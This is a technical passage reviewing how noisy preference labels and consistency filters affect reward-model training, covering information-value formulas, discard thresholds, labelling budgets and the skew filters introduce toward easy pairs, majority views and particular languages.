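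Judges built from newer language models have since caught up on some tests. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model evaluation instructions and tools that it can use as needed. This system averaged 86.2% on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, just ahead of the 85.6% for the Llama model trained on 26 million pairs. With extra evidence for each question, such as reference answers, it reached 89.1%. The comparison leaves out the 40-million-pair version, whose original scores on the same three benchmarks average 88.6%. Skill-RM also writes out its reasoning and sometimes runs tools, so it is slower than a reward model that reads each response once. The proprietary judges in the comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results give little idea of how the best current models would do.

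The clearest weakness is in judging how well responses follow detailed instructions. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests this, *Support Vector Rubrics* reports 64.1% for the Skywork model and 81.9% for its own method. In IF-RewardBench, a newer test, judges rank several responses by how well they follow instructions. *Skill-RM* reports Kendall correlations for this test, where 0 means no relation to the correct ranking and 1 means a perfect match. The Skywork Llama model scored 0.133, the plain Qwen3.5 model 0.411 and Skill-RM 0.524. The Skywork model was still the best of the four conventional reward models tested, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to its data.

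Researchers also use the models to build other datasets and systems. *OpenRubrics* (2025) used the 40-million-pair model and one other reward model to rank responses to science and medical questions, then paired the best with the worst. Any bias the Skywork model acquired from flipped labels could pass into those pairs. *PoEM* (2026) used the Llama model as the reward in experiments on predicting reinforcement learning results. A weighted combination of five smaller Skywork models explained 87% of the variation in the Llama model's scores for different responses to the same prompt, compared with 55% for nine reward models from other groups. If a filter counted votes from several Skywork models, those votes would therefore be largely redundant.

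The models can also fail on kinds of preference that their training data barely covered. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested the Llama model on 291 comparisons between a chatbot response written with stored information about the user and one written without it. The model chose the response written with the information in 81.1% of cases, while people did so in 45.0%. It agreed with people 52.9% of the time, less than the 55.0% it would have got by always choosing the response written without the information. When the researchers removed the stored information from the model's input, it chose the response written with that information only 19.6% of the time, and its agreement with people rose to 58.8%.

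## Choosing how much to discard

The Skywork team dropped 35% of its pool. Other filters described so far range from dropping 5% of pairs to keeping only a few thousand. Discarding data always risks losing some correct labels, and a rough formula for the value of a noisy label shows when that risk is justified.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a random share $e$ of the labels on $n$ pairs is wrong. The pairs then carry roughly as much information as

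$$n_{\text{clean}} = n(1-2e)^2$$

clean pairs. To see why, write a label as +1 if it favours response A and −1 if it favours response B, and let $s$ be the average of the correct labels. Flipping a share $e$ of them changes the average to $(1-e)s - es = (1-2e)s$. The signal shrinks, but each label still varies about as much as before. Averaging $n$ labels divides that variation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to variation is proportional to $(1-2e)\sqrt{n}$, and squaring it gives the formula.

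Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved a bound of this form for Bradley-Terry reward models. They were studying a privacy method that deliberately flips annotators' labels at a known rate. Their bound on the error in the learned reward is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features the reward depends on. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that the flips are independent. It also needs a version of the Bradley-Terry loss $L$ that corrects for the flip rate:

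$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(m) - e\,L(-m)}{1-2e}$$

The average of this loss over random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the same factor of $\frac{1}{1-2e}$ for DPO policies.

The formula is most accurate for close pairs. If careful readers prefer one response with probability $p$, a noisy label favours it with probability $q = e + (1-2e)p$, and the noisy label is worth exactly $(1-2e)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$ times as much as a clean one. With 20% noise, this is 0.36 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.17 at $p = 0.9$. Noise does more damage on clear pairs because clean labels for them would have been very reliable.

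### The break-even rule

By this formula, 100,000 pairs with 20% noise are worth 36,000 clean pairs. If a filter keeps 60,000 of them and brings the noise down to 5%, the smaller set is worth 48,600. In general, a filter that keeps a share $k$ of the pairs and lowers the noise from $e_0$ to $e_1$ pays off when

$$k > \left(\frac{1-2e_0}{1-2e_1}\right)^2$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.44, so the filter could have dropped up to 56% of the pairs without a loss, given the same final noise rate.

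In terms of label counts, the same result is that a set with $R$ right and $W$ wrong labels is worth as much as $(R-W)^2/(R+W)$ correct labels. The table applies this formula to a consistency filter that judges 80% of pairs correctly and whose mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels.

| Wrong labels in the pool | Worth of 100 unfiltered pairs | Worth after filtering | Filter accuracy needed to break even |
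|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 73 | 87% |
| 10% | 64 | 66 | 78% |
| 20% | 36 | 53 | 66% |
| 30% | 16 | 40 | 59% |

The same filter helps a noisy pool a great deal but harms a clean one. At 10% noise, as in the earlier example, the gains and losses almost cancel.

When a filter ranks pairs from most to least suspect, the developer must decide how many to discard. If the rest of the set has a noise rate of $\bar{e}$, dropping a small group raises the total worth only when more than $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\bar{e}}{2}$ of the group's labels are wrong. With 5% noise elsewhere, the threshold is 27.5%, so a group with 20% wrong labels should stay even though it is four times as noisy as the rest. Weighting can do better than any cut, because a pair with a 35% chance of a wrong label is still worth 0.09 of a clean pair if the loss gives it a suitably small weight.

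These rules require an estimate of the noise, which repeated labelling can provide. If two annotators label the same pairs independently, make equally many errors and agree on a share $A$ of the pairs, each label is worth $2A - 1$ of a clean one. At 63% agreement, the figure for HH-RLHF, each label is worth 0.26 of a clean one and the noise rate is about 25%. This calculation counts ambiguous pairs as noise.

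The second annotator should not see the first label, because asking people to confirm an existing label would make a noisy dataset look clean. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many went on to praise the response they had rejected.

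### Experiments that add noise

Researchers can test the formula by flipping labels themselves. Flipping a further share $f$ of the labels multiplies the dataset's information by $(1-2f)^2$ whatever the original noise rate, so existing noise doesn't affect the comparison. Flipping 30% of labels should leave 16% of the information.

Accuracy falls much less than that. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model that would have scored 65% with clean labels would score 51%, barely above guessing.

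Accuracy is robust because it depends only on which response scores higher. With 30% of the labels randomly wrong, the best-fitting model's margin cannot exceed 0.85, as in the earlier example of a 70–30 split, but the right response can still score higher. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they added noise. On UltraFeedback, this improved calibration because the models had been overconfident.

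Wu measured accuracy and margins separately on HH-RLHF, with models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's average margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 33%. The simple model predicts halving at 25%, where $1-2e$ equals one half. Noise also changed what the models relied on. At 50% flips, where the labels carry no information, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.39, up from 0.16 on the original labels.

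The damage from flipped labels appears when someone uses the reward model's scores to choose between responses. Wu had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then judged the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the noise grew and vanished at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

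Large pools of preference pairs can remain useful even when many labels are randomly wrong. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with 300,000 pairs after drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of them wrong. The policy's improvement still followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, though the fit was looser and the trend seemed to need more pairs to appear. By the information formula, 300,000 such pairs would be equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones. Under the square-root-logarithm rule, having 32,000 clean pairs instead of 300,000 would reduce the gain by only 9%.

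Some label errors, such as recording "better" as "slightly better", don't change which response won. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) covers reward models that learn from graded preferences like these. On HelpSteer2, it reports 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels and 75.7% with half of them replaced at random. Shifting labels systematically along the scale, which can produce errors that leave the winner unchanged, gave between 80.8% and 84.6%.

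DPO policies seem more fragile. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a preference being flipped depended on the pair, and both implicit reward accuracy and the quality of the policy's answers fell sharply as flips increased.

### Where the formula breaks down

Random errors average out as a dataset grows, but systematic errors do not. If raters always prefer the longer of two close answers, adding more of their labels will only strengthen that preference in the reward model. Wu compared two kinds of targeted error, each affecting 30% of the pairs. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal mostly intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller model disagreed with the clean model on 23% of preferences after the large-margin flips and 40% after the small-margin flips. The formula gives both datasets the same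 value. One explanation is that clear pairs contain similar information, so the correctly labeled ones outweigh the errors, while close pairs have less support elsewhere in the data.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ensemble study, in which Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by flipping the labels on the 20% of HH-RLHF with the lowest margins. The two studies flipped different shares of the data and used different models, and either difference could matter. A developer would need to check some low-margin labels before assuming that most are wrong or that most are right.

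Near-duplicates are a second problem, because the formula counts every pair as new evidence. Survey statisticians handle clustered data by dividing $n$ by $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. If 100,000 pairs come from 10,000 prompts, with ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 27,000 independent pairs, before allowing for noise. Removing most of the pairs in such a group therefore loses little information. Liu and colleagues removed only pairs whose conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched exactly. That check misses light paraphrases and copies with swapped labels, so the 26 million pairs in the final Skywork set probably contain much less information than 26 million independent pairs would.

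For hard pairs, the formula has the opposite error and understates the loss. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 pairs contrast a working program with one that has a subtle bug, and a filter drops 1,500 of them because its reward model cannot trace the code. The formula gives a loss of 1.5%, but the new model has lost three quarters of its examples of that skill. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Noise therefore tends to be concentrated among the hard pairs, so a strict filter mainly removes the pairs that are hardest to replace.

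### Experiments that remove pairs

Studies that vary the amount removed show small and irregular gains. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) ranked about 8,500 pairs of short summaries by their estimated effect on 100 validation pairs. They removed the pairs ranked most harmful and retrained a reward model with 1 billion parameters. Removing 10% gave the best result, 1.5% above training on the full set. The gain was not statistically significant, and the standard error of an accuracy score on 1,000 test pairs is about 1.6 points. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full set. To save compute, they had also deleted the original posts, so the model judged each summary without seeing the text it summarised.

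Removing good pairs had a much larger effect. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias dropped the 30% of pairs that a simpler gradient measure ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to chance. On this dataset, a filter that mistook useful pairs for harmful ones could lower accuracy far more than a perfect filter could raise it.

The gains are likely to be small. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling a summarisation dataset adds 1.1% to a reward model's accuracy. At that rate, increasing the information in the data from the equivalent of 36,000 clean pairs to 48,600 would add about half a point. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of test pairs or many repeated runs.

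*Clean First, Align Later* uses its eight-model margin filter to discard four different amounts of data from each of four datasets, then trains DPO policies on the rest. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave those policies' answers.

| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
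| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

The paper reports that discarding 20% to 30% of the data works best, but the table supports that on only two of the datasets. On UltraFeedback, the score fell with every increase in the share discarded. On HelpSteer2, the score fell sharply when 10% was removed but recovered when 20% was removed, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of filtering. GPT-4o judged the filtered policy better or tied in more than half of comparisons in nearly every case, but this measure counts ties in the filter's favour and is based on only 200 prompts.

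The benchmark's committee of six public reward models, which has no preset percentage of pairs to discard, did better. Removing the pairs that more than half of the models rejected gave the highest average score of any cleaning method on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs gave lower scores. The researchers read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data, which swapping the labels cannot fix.

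Deng and colleagues made the most extreme cut, keeping only 10% of UltraFeedback, and improved DPO policies by 3 to 8 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Under the information formula, better labels alone cannot explain this gain, because even a perfectly labelled tenth of the data could match the whole only if more than 34% of the original labels were wrong. Deng and colleagues instead propose that noise shrinks a model's learned parameters towards zero, and that selecting pairs with large margins inflates them again. This should matter more for a policy than for a reward model. Halving all of a reward model's scores leaves its rankings unchanged, but a DPO policy with smaller margins has moved less from its starting point.

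### Why the training budget matters

The break-even rule assumes that the model trains on every pair that survives filtering. If a developer has a million pairs but can train on only 100,000, it has to leave out the other 900,000 anyway, and the cleanest tenth is the best choice under the formula. If the developer can train on all million, the same cut would throw away information that the model could have used. Repeating the cleanest tenth ten times would not replace that information, because a model learns less from each repetition.

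Researchers working with other kinds of data reached this conclusion first. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticises setting a quality threshold for web data without considering the compute available for training. It estimates how useful each quality level is and chooses the mixture for a given compute budget. In image classification, Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 for keeping easy examples when data are scarce and hard ones when data are abundant. Neither result transfers directly to preference data, where many apparently hard examples are mislabelled or ambiguous.

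Later work tests parts of this idea on preference data. Shen and colleagues found that larger datasets often failed to improve RewardBench scores, and that 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They recommend reporting how much a full dataset adds over a tenth or a quarter of it. Developers can also make this comparison before filtering, and it takes little compute. If a random quarter does as well as the whole, they can filter strictly.

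*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers pairs whose chosen response is the best of N candidates. When human labels are scarce, it recommends a larger N, so that each comparison is more informative. When models supply the labels cheaply, it recommends a smaller N and more comparisons. Finding the best candidate in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, not the roughly $\log_2 N$ given in the paper, which is the number of rounds. For eight candidates, that means seven comparisons instead of three.

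None of these preference studies varies filter strictness and training budget together, so the best combination for a reward model still has to be measured on the pool being filtered.

### What the labels cost

Money limits the choice as well, because better labels let a developer keep more pairs. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the cost of a pipeline like theirs:

$$B \approx c_H\,|D_{\text{gold}}| + c_{L1}\,|D_{\text{silver}}| + c_{L2}\,|D_{\text{Stage 2}}|$$

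Each term is a price per pair multiplied by a number of pairs. The team estimates that its human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 each and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, so another team might pay more. The formula leaves out the compute for retraining reward models.

The paper's example has a budget of $50,000 and assumes prices of $0.50 per gold label, $0.05 per silver label and $0.01 per Stage 2 pair. Buying 100,000 gold labels would use the whole budget, so the paper suggests buying 50,000 for $25,000 and spending the other $25,000 on 500,000 silver labels and several million Stage 2 pairs. But the silver labels alone cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for Stage 2. Screening three million pairs would bring the total to $80,000.

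An allocation that fits the budget could look like this.

| Purchase | Pairs | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels to guide the pipeline | 30,000 | $0.50 | $15,000 |
| Gold labels kept apart for testing | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Silver labels | 200,000 | $0.05 | $10,000 |
| Stage 2 screening | 2,000,000 | $0.01 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $50,000 |

At the Skywork team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, the 40,000 gold labels would take three to five months. The main risk is that 30,000 guiding labels may be too few. The paper suggests that around 100,000 are enough for a strong gold reward model, but does not test smaller sets.

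The information formula helps explain why gold labels deserve a large share of the money. About three quarters of the Skywork pairs are objective. Combined with the agreement rates reported earlier, this implies that language models matched the gold labels on about 72% of pairs when working alone and about 91% when given retrieved gold examples. If agreement with the gold labels measures accuracy, a silver label is worth 0.19 of a clean one without those examples and 0.66 with them. Across 200,000 silver labels, the examples add the equivalent of about 94,000 clean pairs, three times the number of gold labels that $15,000 buys. But the calculation overstates the value of silver labels, because language models share biases that more labels will not average out.

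Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than some threshold, such as 0.3 points on the average benchmark score. A threshold that small is too fine, since reward models trained on similar subsets of their data differed by up to 0.6 points. A million pairs also becomes a smaller proportion of the dataset as the dataset grows.

A more reliable rule is to keep doubling the curated set, train with several random seeds at each size, and stop when two consecutive doublings bring gains no larger than the differences between seeds. In the allocation above, Stage 2 could run at 250,000 pairs, then 500,000, one million and two million. If neither the doubling to 500,000 nor the doubling to one million brings a clear gain, the developer stops at one million pairs with $10,000 unspent, enough for 20,000 more gold labels.

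## How a filter tilts the data toward easy pairs

Training on increasingly large curated sets shows when more pairs stop helping, but not which kinds of pair the filter removed. Models agree with labels most often on easy pairs, so a consistency filter raises the share of easy pairs in the data, even when it works as intended. This is one form of skew, a difference between the filtered set and the population it should represent. Filtering can also change the mix of topics and languages, and whose preferences the data records.

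### The survival formula

Suppose that a pair's label is right with probability $a$ and that the filtering model ranks the pair correctly with probability $b$. If their errors are independent, the pair survives when both are right or both are wrong:

$$S = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

The second form shows that survival drops towards 50% as the accuracy of either the label or the model approaches chance. Both are usually closer to chance on hard pairs.

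An invented pool of 100,000 pairs shows the size of the effect.

| Group | Pairs | Label accuracy | Model accuracy | Survival | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50,000 | 95% | 97% | 92.3% | 46,150 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 30,000 | 85% | 80% | 71.0% | 21,300 | 4.2% |
| Hard | 20,000 | 70% | 60% | 54.0% | 10,800 | 22.2% |

The filter keeps 78,250 pairs and raises overall label accuracy, the usual measure of a filter's success, from 87% to 95.7%. But the share of hard pairs falls from 20% to 13.8%. The filter removes 5,600 (40%) of the 14,000 correctly labeled hard pairs, and 22% of the hard pairs it keeps are mislabeled.

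Even a perfect filter, one that removed every wrong label and nothing else, would lower the share of hard pairs to 16.1%, because hard pairs are mislabeled more often. The rest of the drop comes from the model's mistakes.

The accuracies are invented, but real data show a similar drop. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used human ratings of translations to build easy and hard pairs, so the difficulty didn't depend on the models it tested. An easy pair contains the best and worst of five translations, and a hard pair contains two of the middle three with similar ratings. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B averaged 91% accuracy on the easy pairs and 68% on the hard ones. Even with perfect labels, a filter using that model would drop about 9% of the easy pairs and 32% of the hard ones.

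Liu and colleagues measured the loss of good labels more directly for their Skywork pipeline by asking people to judge samples of the pairs that different filters would keep or flip. When the filter was an 8-billion-parameter reward model of their own from 2024, people disagreed with 43% of the flips, so a large share of the labels it would have rejected were probably correct. When the filter combined the pipeline's two reward models, people disagreed with only 8% of the flips and with 14% of the labels on kept pairs.

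Those last two figures are hard to extend to the whole pool. If they held for all 14 million discarded pairs and all 26 million kept ones, about 41% of the original labels would have been wrong, a very high rate for public datasets. The flipped sample may have contained clearer cases than the discarded pairs as a whole. The figures also aren't split by difficulty, so they don't show how many hard pairs the filter lost.

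### Stricter filters and shared errors

Developers often respond to wrong labels by adding a second model or requiring a larger margin. The table shows the results of applying several such filters to the same invented pool. The last column shows how many clean pairs would carry as much information as the surviving hard pairs, using the information formula $n(1-2e)^2$.

| Filter | Pairs kept | Label accuracy | Hard share | Wrong labels among hard pairs | Worth of hard pairs |
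|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 87.0% | 20.0% | 30% | 3,200 |
| One model | 78,250 | 95.7% | 13.8% | 22% | 3,330 |
| Two models, independent errors | 67,195 | 98.3% | 8.9% | 16% | 2,770 |
| Two models, correlated errors | 72,060 | 97.1% | 11.3% | 20% | 2,990 |
| One model, probability of at least 0.8 | 62,120 | 97.9% | 9.1% | 18% | 2,280 |

Filtering with one model raises the hard group's worth only slightly, from 3,200 to about 3,330, because the cleaner labels barely make up for the lost pairs. Requiring a second, independent model lowers it to 2,770. The second model also reduces the worth of the medium pairs, from about 17,850 to 15,790, and of the easy pairs, from 45,850 to 44,690. Overall label accuracy still rises to 98.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the two-model filter, even though it leaves less information in every group.

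Real models don't err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, according to a standard formula for correlated votes. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

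Kohli's other tests used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human answers. On one of these sets, all nine models agreed on 319 questions, and their answer differed from the human majority's on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Better models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

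The fourth row of the table uses Kohli's correlation of 0.44 within each group. The second model then makes many of the same mistakes as the first, so it removes fewer correctly labelled hard pairs, which reduces the skew. But it is also less useful because it catches fewer wrong labels.

Labels and models can share errors, as when a rater and a reward model both favour the longer answer. If these errors had a correlation of 0.3 on the hard pairs, a one-model filter would keep about 13,500 of those pairs instead of 10,800. Hard pairs would then make up a larger share of the filtered data, but 28% of their labels would be wrong and the group's worth would fall to about 2,670. Even a correlation of 0.05 would cancel the filter's small gain in worth, from 3,200 to 3,330.

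Raising the threshold also removes hard pairs, because their margins tend to be small. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), work on DPO commonly discards difficult pairs. In the last row of the table, a pair is kept only if the model gives the chosen response a probability of at least 0.8, the threshold that He and colleagues used for self-training. This row assumes that margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The resulting share of hard pairs, 9.1%, is close to the share with two independent models, but more of the hard labels are wrong and their worth is the lowest in the table. A very confident model can still be wrong, whereas two independent models are less likely to make the same mistake.

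Filtering does the most harm where the model is right less than half the time. Park and colleagues tested judges on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs set a plain correct answer against a polished one that misses the point. In one group of these pairs, GPT-3.5 chose correctly only 20.1% of the time and GPT-4o 79.1%. If 90% of the labels on such pairs are right, a filter that keeps only the pairs where a model with GPT-3.5's accuracy agrees with the label would keep 26% of them, and the share of wrong labels would rise from 10% to 31%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but one of the Skywork reward models from 2024 also did worse than guessing on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

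### The pairs that annotators skip

Human annotators can skew the data toward easy pairs before any model filters it. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in their pool with extremely ambiguous labels. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. The team's annotators therefore began with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide.

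Both rules make sense for people with limited time, and the second removes many pairs that have no right answer. But annotators can also fail to decide because a question is too hard for them. The team notes that some pairs needed a specialist or a language model with tools. The second rule could therefore also remove hard pairs that have a definite answer from the gold set.

The order of work matters because the gold set guides most of the pipeline. If the gold set contains few controversial pairs, retrieval will probably find few more, since it matches pairs partly on controversy. In Stage 2, the gold reward model would then be able to veto pairs of types that were rare in its training data. This is an inference from the design, as the team didn't measure how much the initial priority affected these later steps.

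Language models labeled 74.8% of the pool objective and rated 73.8% low in controversy, 20.0% medium and 6.2% high. These figures cover the whole pool, so they don't show how the filter changed the proportions.

Differences in judging accuracy alone would probably have changed the subjective share only slightly. If 80% of the original labels in both groups were right, a filter as accurate as the guided language models (93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones) would lower that share from about 25% to 24%. Of the labels that remained, 4.5% of the subjective ones would be wrong, compared with 1.8% of the objective ones.

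The team later thought of a better way to choose pairs, based on language models' descriptions of how the two responses differ. Doing this for millions of pairs would have cost too much.

### Whose preferences survive

When several people label a pair, most datasets record only the majority's choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues, for example, that if 60% of a population prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on their combined preferences will serve the 40% badly.

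Majority voting followed by filtering can remove more of a minority view than either step alone. If three people drawn at random from that population vote on each pair, about 65% of the majority labels will favour the direct answer and 35% the careful one. A reward model trained on those labels will tend to score direct answers higher, so nearly all the labels favouring careful answers will contradict its scores. A consistency filter using that model could then remove almost all of the 35%, leaving data in which everyone seems to prefer direct answers.

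*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the size of this loss because it filters in the opposite direction. It trains reward models for minority groups and keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the group's label, about a third to a half of the data. An ordinary consistency filter using the same general model would discard roughly those pairs, which are the ones that set the group apart. Some of them must be labelling errors, so the figure is an upper estimate of the real preferences lost.

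Majority rule can discard popular answers too. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79% of the prompts it studied, at least one response other than the winner also had majority support. Annotators who must pick a single winner can't record that they would also have accepted another response.

Dataset creators may also remove samples with high annotator disagreement before release. Zhang and colleagues note that this is why the public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 of the roughly 12,000 annotated pairs.

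LLM judges do not restore the balance. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should comply with a risky request or refuse it, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and rated the rest as ties. If the original labels were evenly divided and a filter kept only those the judge supports, about 79% of the remaining labels would favour compliance. A reward model trained on them would learn to favour compliance with risky requests, even though half of the original labels favoured refusal.

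### Languages and topics

The survival formula also implies that a filter will discard more good pairs in languages where its model ranks pairs less accurately. Gureja and colleagues translated RewardBench into 23 languages and found that ordinary reward models and DPO models scored on average more than 8% lower than in English, while LLM judges scored 3% lower. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. If 90% of the labels in each language were right, a filter using this model would keep 74% of the Spanish pairs and 61% of the Hebrew ones. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 81.9% to 85.2%, so a filter using it would keep between 76% and 78% of the pairs in every language.

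These results are for models from 2024. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beats the benchmark's original baselines, so the loss may now be smaller. But Wijaya and Winata wrote in *mR3* (2025) that LLM judges which work well in English do not generalise well to other languages. The benchmark's chat, safety and reasoning prompts are also translations from English, so it barely tests questions that depend on local knowledge or customs.

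A filter that also sets a minimum score for the chosen response can skew the mix of languages in the opposite direction. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same content in 23 languages and found that models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. With one cut-off for all languages, the share of responses accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the models ranked most pairs correctly.

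In one of the authors' examples, a prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. A Skywork reward model correctly scored the response that challenged the premise higher in both English and Ukrainian. But it gave the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the cut-off. A shift that raises both scores in a pair by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, so it doesn't affect a plain consistency filter, but it does affect recipes such as UltraMix's, which also required fairly high scores for chosen responses.

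Topics differ in the same way as languages. Djuhera and colleagues, who built UltraMix, suggest that their reward model contradicted fewer labels in code because syntax errors and missing features make the worse program easy to spot. In the broader datasets, they suggest, some pairs contain nearly identical responses. An agreement filter would therefore raise the share of code in a merged pool. Within the code, it would probably favour pairs in which the worse program has obvious faults over pairs in which it has subtle bugs.

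### What the skew does to a reward model

The most predictable effect is inflated test accuracy. Developers often filter a dataset before splitting it into training and test pairs, so the test set loses its hard pairs too. Suppose a new reward model matches the filtering model's accuracy on each group in the invented pool (97%, 80% and 60%). It would score 84.5% against perfect labels on the original mix.

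| Test labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect labels, original mix | 84.5% |
| Original noisy labels | 78.3% |
| Filtered labels, if the new model's errors are independent of the filter's | 85.9% |
| Filtered labels, if the errors have a correlation of 0.44 | 92.1% |

The last case is the most realistic, because a model trained on filtered data probably learns some of the filter's mistakes. The model's score would be nearly eight points too high, although it would get 40% of the original hard pairs wrong.

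These figures are calculated, but measured results are consistent with them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3% on RewardBench in tests by Liu and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues found that it agreed with only 65.1% of individual annotators' labels on MultiPref, which includes many pairs on which annotators disagreed. This gap could have several causes. Liu and colleagues also noticed, but did not measure, that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner. A high benchmark score may therefore be a poor measure of how well a reward model judges the close pairs that a filter removed.

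A filter could also make a reward model rely more on shortcuts such as length. Park and colleagues trained a judge on ordinary preference data and found that length noticeably skewed its judgments once the bad response was more than twice as long as the good one. A filter with that weakness would discard many of the pairs that could teach a model not to favor a response for its length. If the chosen response were the longer one in half of a pool's pairs, a filter with the early WorldPM models' accuracies (82% on those pairs and 57% on the rest) would raise that share to 59%. The next model could then learn that longer answers are usually better.

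None of these studies measured that whole chain, and the closest evidence is mixed. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) attributes strong length bias in reward models to their failure to learn clear features from most of their data. Removing the easiest examples from one dataset made this problem worse, which suggests that easy pairs can protect against shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their models tended to pick up irrelevant signals such as text format. Removing conflicting pairs may therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts.

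The final Skywork models are also evidence against a simple link between filtering and shortcuts. On RM-Bench, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 97.0% on easy comparisons and 86.5% on hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The previous leader, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 92.1% and 54.0%. A filter built on careful human labels can evidently avoid passing on a preference for style.

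Finally, a reward model trained mostly on clear contrasts will probably have difficulty telling similar answers apart, because its training data contains few close pairs. This matters more as the policy improves during reinforcement learning. The policy produces fewer obviously bad responses, so the reward model increasingly has to compare good answers with slightly better ones.

This effect, too, is mainly an inference. In the closest experiment, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) discarded the pairs with the smallest score gaps, trained policies directly on the remaining preferences, and tested them on two instruction-following benchmarks. With 20% or 40% of the pairs removed, the choice of filtering rule made almost no difference. With 90% removed, performance fell sharply on both benchmarks, and the paper concludes that it helps to keep some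 harder pairs. Part of that drop may come from having so little data left.

For reward models, the Skywork results again show no clear harm. The team used its models to pick the best of up to 32 responses on five tests of correctness, and the results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, except for one small model on graduate-level science questions. The Ties section of RewardBench 2 tests whether a model gives equally good answers similar scores. The new Llama model scored 81.2% on it, up from 74.1% for its predecessor of the same size. It might have scored higher if trained on more close pairs, but the team didn't train a version to test this.

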